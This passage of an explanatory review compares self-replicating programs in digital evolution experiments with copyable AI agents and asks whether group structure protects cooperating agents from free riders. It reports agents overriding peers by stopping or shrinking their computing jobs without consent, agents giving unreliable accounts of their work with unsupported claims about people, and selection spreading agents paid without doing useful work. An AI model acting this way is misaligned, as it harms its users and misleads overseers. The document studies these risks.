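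One extra instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it. If a program steals 16 units, it gains 12.8 and the other 3.2 disappear. The next table shows a program's change in energy over one round, after it receives 24 units and uses 11 for copying.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

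A program gets 12.8 more units of energy by stealing than by not stealing, whatever its partner does, but when both steal, they end up with less than if neither had. In a standard model with random partners and no memory of earlier meetings, thieves would take over.

Jha and colleagues compared programs that met random partners with programs on a grid, where each met only its four immediate neighbours. When all programs received the same energy, stealing stayed rare in both arrangements, with or without continuing mutation. In the test without mutation, thieves persisted but stayed below 20 per cent of the population.

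### Does waste explain why theft stays rare?

Thieves can run out of energy before they finish copying themselves. Let ε be the energy each program receives, L the number of writes needed to replicate, δ the amount taken per theft and α the fraction that the thief keeps. If a thief steals with every write, each write uses one unit and destroys another (1 − α)δ. A pair without reserves runs out before the thief has finished if

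2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

With ε = 24, L = 11 and α = 0.8, this happens when δ is above about 17. The test without mutation fits this prediction, since there was much less stealing at δ = 32 than at δ = 16.

But programs can save up to 255 units between rounds, and a pair with 300 units would run out only if δ were above about 131. Another experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that starvation is the main cause. Jha and colleagues ran a well-mixed population with four values of α and six values of δ from 4 to 64, and made STEAL easier to evolve by giving it a single-byte code. The table compares the formula's limit with the average share of thieves.

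| Share of stolen energy kept (α) | Pair runs out if δ is above | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 | 21% |
| 50% | 6.7 | 17% |
| 75% | 13.5 | 21% |
| 95% | 67 | 20% |

The formula predicts starvation at every tested δ except the smallest when α is 25 per cent, and at none of them when α is 95 per cent, but thieves were about equally common in both cases. Larger thefts also did not consistently make thieves rarer. The thieves' share was 7.5 per cent at δ = 24 and 30 per cent at δ = 64.

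Jha and colleagues also conclude that waste alone is not enough. They suggest that the result depends on when copying happens, and they test this in a simpler model with random pairs. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each. When a thief meets a cooperator, the thief gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. Two thieves lose 0.5 each. One member of the pair then replaces the other's strategy with its own, and the member with more energy is more likely to do so.

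When the energy after the theft decided the winner, thieves took over, even though mutual theft wasted energy. For example, if a thief and a cooperator each begin with 10 units, the thief has 13.5 after the theft and the cooperator has 8, which gives the thief a 63 per cent chance of winning. Cooperators took over when the energy before the theft decided the winner, or when copying came before any chance to steal. If the timing could also evolve, cooperators took over unless mutual theft increased the pair's total energy, and even then they kept a substantial share of the population.

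The timing of theft matters because a copy takes over the energy of the program it replaces. Suppose two programs have 100 units of energy each, and one is about to overwrite the other. If it does so without stealing, the two resulting copies have 200 units between them. If it first steals 50 units and loses 10 of them in the process, the copies have only 190. A program that would have overwritten the other anyway is taking energy from its own future copy, so theft helps only if it changes which program gets overwritten.

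Jha and colleagues recorded one encounter in which a thief lost to a cooperator. The cooperator began with 200 units of energy and the thief with 157. The thief stole twice and ended up with more energy, but the cooperator had already overwritten the thief's instruction for stealing. When the thief's processor returned to that point, it jumped to a command that stopped it. The cooperator then copied itself over the thief, and the copy took over the thief's 177 units, including the stolen energy.

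In the full simulation, a theft immediately makes the thief faster, so programs could in principle behave as they do in the version where thieves win. Jha and colleagues do not establish what determines which kind of timing evolves.

### Uneven energy and more complex programs

The grid made a much larger difference when some locations received more energy than others. Programs with random partners remained simple and low in energy. On the grid, efficient replicators appeared in high-energy areas and later spread to areas with less energy. Average energy at the end of the runs was almost nine standard deviations higher on the grid, and measured complexity was also much higher.

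A likely reason is that a program on the grid places its copy next to itself, where the energy supply is similar. With random partners, the copy can end up anywhere. The mixed populations collapsed by losing energy and complexity, but they did not die out, because every pair splits into two programs again. These measurements alone do not show that thieves caused the collapse. Uneven energy is therefore a reason to prefer local interaction, but only indirect evidence that local interaction protects against exploitation.

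The complexity measure is how far the population's code can be compressed beyond what the frequencies of single bytes would allow. Both intricate programs and many copies of the same program raise it. With even energy, programs on the grid scored higher but were also more alike, so part of the difference in scores may come from this similarity.

Results from arithmetic tasks are easier to interpret. Jha and colleagues rewarded programs for adding a constant to their own number or, in a joint task, for adding their number to their partner's. Each program received six times the usual 24 units if both solved the joint task and five times if both worked alone. If one worked alone while the other solved the joint task, the first received seven times the usual units and the second received two times. The programs still came to favour the joint task. Stealing increased at first as they learned to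 solve it, then declined. They solved it significantly more often on the grid than with random partners.

Complete isolation can also hold programs back. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, divided about 524,000 programs among 32 grids, each with its own mathematical task. A program's partner was a neighbour 95 per cent of the time and otherwise came from anywhere in the population. Populations working on a single hard task in isolation failed, but occasional exchange let solutions to easier tasks spread and serve as starting points for harder ones. The programs had no instruction for stealing, so the benefit of exchange did not have to outweigh the harm from spreading thieves.

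### What "cooperative" means here

Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it does not steal while replicating. Such a program still tries to overwrite its partner and gives no help with copying, so it is not a cooperator in the sense used for replicases. A program that steals is not a typical parasite either, because it carries its own copying code. The experiment shows that programs can evolve to avoid wasting energy while they compete to replace each other.

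Jha and colleagues also excluded thieves that keep everything they steal. Two such thieves would lose nothing by stealing from each other, and individual and shared interests would not conflict. The share of thieves did not rise when they kept 95 per cent of what they stole, which suggests that the result does not need much waste. But the result provides little evidence about parasites that take resources without destroying any.

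In a variant of the simulation, stealing spread widely even though programs on the grid met only their neighbours. The richer program always acted first, a theft took 16 units of energy, and only programs with fewer than 128 units received new energy. Theft could therefore bring more energy into the system, because a victim that fell below 128 units would receive new energy again. Jha and colleagues take this as evidence that selection favours stealing when it raises the energy available and suppresses it otherwise.

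### Random pairs are still small groups

The simulation pairs programs at random, so they have no fixed neighbours, but the population still isn't well mixed like a stirred solution. During a round, each pair has its own memory and energy, which no other program can reach, so a parasite wastes only its own pair's energy. In effect, the simulation puts two founders in each temporary compartment, lets them copy, and then pools all the programs.

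Random grouping alone would not be enough, as Fontanari and Santos showed with a model of help that goes only to others. But a program that overwrites its partner early in a round spends the rest of the round with its own copy, so any energy it leaves behind benefits a relative. In Taylor's model, offspring that helped each other before dispersing had the same advantage.

The systems also differ in what happens to a program that loses its copying code. Cicala and colleagues point out that a program that can't replicate is eventually overwritten by one that can. In Hickinbotham and colleagues' system, a string without copying code can still be copied by others, and it is copied faster because it is shorter. Local interaction therefore isn't necessary for every kind of self-copying program, but it matters much more when a program can rely on others to copy it.

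Jha and colleagues found a sign of this in their system. They switched off STEAL and took the energy for each operation from the program whose memory it used, regardless of which processor ran it. Programs evolved that ran copying code in their partner's half of the loop, using the partner's energy. This dependence on a partner rarely lasted outside the grid. Replicators that had evolved with random partners and plenty of energy broke down into unstable two-byte fragments when the researchers tried to establish them in a new population.

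## Copyable AI agents and free-riding copies

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its behaviour depends on the model, a system prompt (standing instructions) and any memory it has built up. All of these are files, so anyone with access to them can make as many copies of the agent as the available computers can run.

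Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish types usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. The most successful AI agents will therefore probably have undesirable traits, he argues. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also lists selection pressures among the risks of having many interacting agents, along with the risk that small changes to agents or their connections can greatly alter what a whole group does.

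*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, whereas a selfish replicator in the RNA models is a parasite that exploits other replicators. Agents could cooperate with each other on something that harms people, so protecting their cooperation is not always desirable.

### How the terms carry over

| RNA models | AI agents |
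|---|---|
| Replicator | The model, prompt or strategy that someone copies to set up another agent |
| Help in being copied | Work that earns a group money or computing time, which pays for more copies |
| Parasite | A variant that contributes less than the others but multiplies at least as fast |
| Neighbourhood | The agents that share messages, files or a budget |
| Compartment | A team with its own budget, memory and permissions |
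| Selection among compartments | Owners expand or copy productive teams and close the others |

An RNA replicase does the copying itself, but a computer can copy an AI agent's file without the agent's help. An agent's contribution therefore helps it multiply only if someone rewards the group for the group's output, as was true of the ribozyme in Matsumura and colleagues' sorted droplets.

Some agents could start new copies of themselves, and their numbers would depend on how much computing power they obtained. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents into a simulated world where they gathered energy and could reproduce. Most reproduced soon after reaching the 150 units of energy needed to do so, and the population grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths. The researchers disabled attacking and sharing in this test, so it does not show whether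 free riders would have spread.

People can also copy an agent because it performs well, for example when a company sets up ten more agents with its best agent's prompt. When people do the copying, agents don't need to want to multiply or be able to do so themselves, and a free rider spreads only if it looks good to those people.

### The argument for optimism

The case for expecting structure to protect cooperating agents has four premises:

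1. Free riders lower their group's output.
2. Agents interact mostly within their group or with a few neighbours.
3. Groups with more free riders lose resources, or their owners shut them down.
4. This happens faster than free riders spread to other groups.

If all four premises hold, free riders can make up a growing share of their own group and still decline overall. The rates compared in the fourth premise are the same ones that determine whether groups of RNA leave enough parasite-free successors.

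### Do free riders lower their group's output?

An agent can gain by free-riding in the standard public-goods game, a common test of cooperation. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a version in which each of ten agents can put up to 20 tokens per round into a shared pool. The pool grows fivefold and the agents split it equally, so each token contributed returns five tokens to the group but only half a token to its giver. If everyone gives everything, each agent ends the round with 100 tokens. If one agent keeps its 20, it ends with 110 and the others with 90, and the group's total falls from 1,000 to 920.

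*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, become free riders in such games, so better reasoning does not necessarily make agents contribute more.

When a group has to reach a target, a single free rider may do far more damage or none at all. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with five language models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units per round into a pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units after ten rounds, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

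Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, with nearly every copy giving exactly 2 units per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the copies, the groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 still reached the target with Qwen because they gave more than they needed to. In such groups, a mild free rider even raises the total payoff, since units beyond the target bring no benefit. Selection on output would not remove this free rider, just as the droplet sorter did not remove soft parasites.

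Output can also fall when no agent is a free-riding variant. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the teams achieved 12 per cent and the single agent 32 per cent.

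Larger teams had more idle agents. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four (between two and three agents) to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen (between one and two), although the scenarios also differed between team sizes. An idle agent usually gets nothing done for its own user either, so idleness here looks more like failed coordination than free riding.

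*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on AI teams with a shared goal. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, running on the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep average costs below a limit, but no program could do both. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs built by a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

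The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Team members tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix the harmful results they found. Averaged over the models, a single agent did 24 points better than a team, but the gap shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix. The link was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender.

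These two studies are evidence about cooperation among agents whose numbers and types stay fixed, without replication. They also reveal free riding that selection cannot remove. When every agent in a team is a copy of the same model, replacing an idle one with a fresh copy puts the same model in the same situation. Changing the team's size or roles is more likely to help.

### Do agents interact locally?

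Teams and shared folders limit which agents work together, but many agents also connect through a common service. A heavily used agent or service resembles a hub, a network member with far more connections than most. *NetworkGames* (2025) simulated language-model agents with assigned personalities playing games against their neighbours. On networks with hubs, changing the personalities of the hubs, which made up less than a tenth of the population, raised cooperation from 28 to 67 per cent. A free rider at a hub could affect many neighbourhoods at once, though the agents in these simulations did not multiply.

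The shape of the network may matter less when players can change their behaviour without being replaced. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed language-model agents on networks from an earlier experiment with people. In that experiment, cooperation had settled at similar levels on every network.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes a population of 50 GPT-4o agents whose prompts replicated and mutated over 100 generations while the agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperation persisted on every network. It was highest on networks with several hubs and swung widely when everyone was connected to everyone else or to one central agent. A well-mixed population of RNA replicases would collapse, but even the fully connected agents did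 not, probably because players in a repeated game can stop helping a partner that defects, which an RNA replicase cannot do.

Group size has a clearer effect. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a language model and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models had already written strategies and turned them into code. In each generation, users played four 20-round games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random. The better the other user had done, the more likely the first was to copy that user's model and attitude, which makes this a study of replication.

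The games were a public-goods game, a game in which half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game about sharing a resource that regrows. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent (the worst possible group result) to 100 per cent (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
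|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that selection among groups helped the collective users in small groups. But random grouping alone should not be enough, because in Fontanari and Santos's model cooperators can increase from rarity only if the benefit multiplier is larger than the group size, and here it was 2 in groups of four. A more likely explanation is that the strategies responded to earlier rounds. The collective strategies of Claude and GPT, for example, behaved roughly as if they cooperated whenever at least one of three partners had just done so. Contributors also lost less in small groups, where they got back half of each unit they gave, compared with about 3 per cent in groups of 64.

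The figures for small groups are also less favourable to cooperation than they look. Without any selection, random mutation between two attitudes would keep each at about 50 per cent, so selection favoured collective users only in the shared-resource game, and only slightly. Welfare was high in that game partly because Gemini's selfish strategies did little damage in small groups.

In the simulation, users played in small groups but could copy anyone in the population. Unlike a parasite on a mineral surface, a free-riding prompt can therefore spread directly to teams that have had no contact with it. Agents can interact locally while their copies spread as if the population were well mixed.

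Owners can keep cooperators together by copying whole teams. But an exact copy of a team includes its free riders, so the owner has to find and remove them.

### Do groups with free riders lose out?

Whether free riding spreads depends on whether people copy successful agents or successful groups. In the public-goods game above, the free rider earns 110 tokens, more than any other agent, so someone who copies the best-paid agent will spread free riding. But the mixed group averages only 92 tokens per agent, compared with 100 in a group where everyone contributes. Someone who picks the richer group and copies any of its members will therefore spread cooperation.

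*When groups attract* (2026) compares such rules and finds the same pattern. Copying successful individuals tends to favour defectors. Copying from successful groups, regardless of how well each member did, favours cooperators and makes them less likely to switch to defection.

Huynh and colleagues calculated which model would spread by imitation from the payoffs in their games, without running a population of multiplying agents. When the whole population was one group of six, selection most favoured Qwen3-235B. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, this lowered the share of groups that reached the target to 47 per cent, from 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

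Suppose, for example, that five players give 20 units each and the sixth gives 18 by skipping the last round, leaving the pool 2 units short. With a 90 per cent risk of losing what they kept, the free rider can expect to keep 2.2 units and each of the others 2, so the free rider does best in the group. A full contributor in another group that reached the target keeps 20. Imitation can therefore favour full contributors only when players copy members of other groups. The result did not hold when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the competing models.

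Huynh and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues that comes closer to testing the third premise directly. Prompts became defectors under selection among individuals but stayed cooperative under selection among groups.

Competition between groups can also change behaviour when no group disappears. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had two teams of three agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, without copying or replacing any agents. For two of the three models tested, cooperation was highest in the combined condition, where agents played both teammates and rivals and the teams competed for the higher total score. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, because the researchers told agents to maximise their own score in one condition, the team's score in another and both in the combined condition. Agents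 also played each other as teammates only in the combined condition.

In practice, owners may reward something other than cooperation. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let prompts evolve in populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. When an agent ran out of money, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule and had no memory, so they could not plan around it.

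One market paid agents 100 units for every answer and fined them 500 for each wrong one. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Another market paid 100 units whether the answer was right or wrong, but charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) that the agent produced. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, and average output fell from 309 to 160 tokens. An agent producing 309 tokens lost about 209 units per round and used up its initial 1,000 in about five rounds. Agents that gave shorter answers survived longer, but those answers were usually wrong. In eight of the ten runs of this market, the whole final population descended from one original prompt.

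These agents did not work in groups, so the study tests replication but not the protection of cooperators. It does show how selection can spread agents that get paid without doing useful work if the payment rule doesn't measure that work. The same could happen if owners compared teams only by cost.

Judging groups by their output can also reward the wrong behaviour. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An owner who kept the highest-scoring teams would therefore tend to keep agents that override their peers.

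Groups can also succeed by exploiting other groups. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) analyses a mathematical model, without AI agents, in which selection worked against cooperation both within and among groups unless the population had spatial structure. Cooperation needed local selection but not selection across the whole population. Akdeniz and van Veelen found that local competition made cooperation harder, so whether local competition helps depends on how the groups interact. If a company's teams compete for customers by exploiting each other's work, selection could work against cooperation both within and among teams.

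### Can owners act before free riders spread?

Suppose a company's teams renew their agents every day, and free riders double relative to the others each time. If free riders begin as one agent in a thousand, they make up about half of the population after ten days, so a monthly comparison of teams would come too late. The comparison would be even less useful if all the teams took their agents from one shared library, because free riders would then be about equally common in every team, and group selection needs differences between groups.

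A shared model creates the same difficulty more suddenly. If an update makes every copy contribute less, every team changes on the same day, and closing the least productive teams does not remove the cause. Owners also can't easily predict which tasks will be affected. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, but the smallest in the news-recommender task, at 3 percentage points.

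Owners of AI agents have some advantages that no RNA system has. Computers can copy files without errors, so copying need not produce the steady supply of accidental parasites that overwhelms replicases. A team of agents that receives only exact copies and no outside instructions might never acquire a new variant.

But exact copies of a model can act differently because of chance, their roles or their conversations, as the idle agents in large teams did. People also change prompts and models deliberately, and variants written by a language model may follow that model's habits. In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), strategies replicated because the best-performing half of each generation survived and passed them to newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o.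 The experiment could not separate the effects of selection from those of biases in how the models wrote new strategies.

Identical agents can also cooperate badly because they all do the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts had to choose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. If all nine chose the larger service, they completed six jobs. If each had chosen it independently with 81 per cent probability, they would have completed about 7.3 on average. To complete all eight, the agents would have had to split up between the services. Any attempt to keep copies identical therefore has to preserve some useful variation, such as different roles.

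Owners can also keep a clean copy of an agent or a whole team and restore it when something goes wrong. An infected protocell produces a clean daughter only by chance, but an owner with a good backup can restore a clean copy every time. The backup must predate the free riding, and restoring it discards any useful changes made since. The benefit will not last long if the original agent starts free riding whenever it works in a large team.

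Designed rules can prevent failures that a fresh start does not. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, agents placed shared orders for their users and often failed to meet one user's explicit request. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 45.5 per cent honoured the request without any change. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1 per cent. Letting only one lead agent check out gave 47.4 per cent, barely more than rerunning alone. In the computing-budget setting, however, adding a lead agent always improved the teams' results.

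Owners also have to recognise free riders before they can remove them. They can see from logs which agents acted, but not always whether the work was useful or whether someone else would have done it. Agents' accounts of their work may be unreliable. In the shared-order setting, an AI judge found unsupported claims about people in 58 per cent of Opus 5 team runs and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5 runs, although the researchers had not checked the judge against human assessments.

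The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied did not reliably solve their problem by reviewing each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and authorised to change any part of it. This supports the reply that owners can audit and repair groups, provided the auditor can see the whole result and act on it.

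When agents belong to different people, each owner can restore or replace their own agent, but there may be nobody who can close the whole group. The users in Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios had no common goal, and the researchers point out that systems that arise without a central designer may have no team lead.
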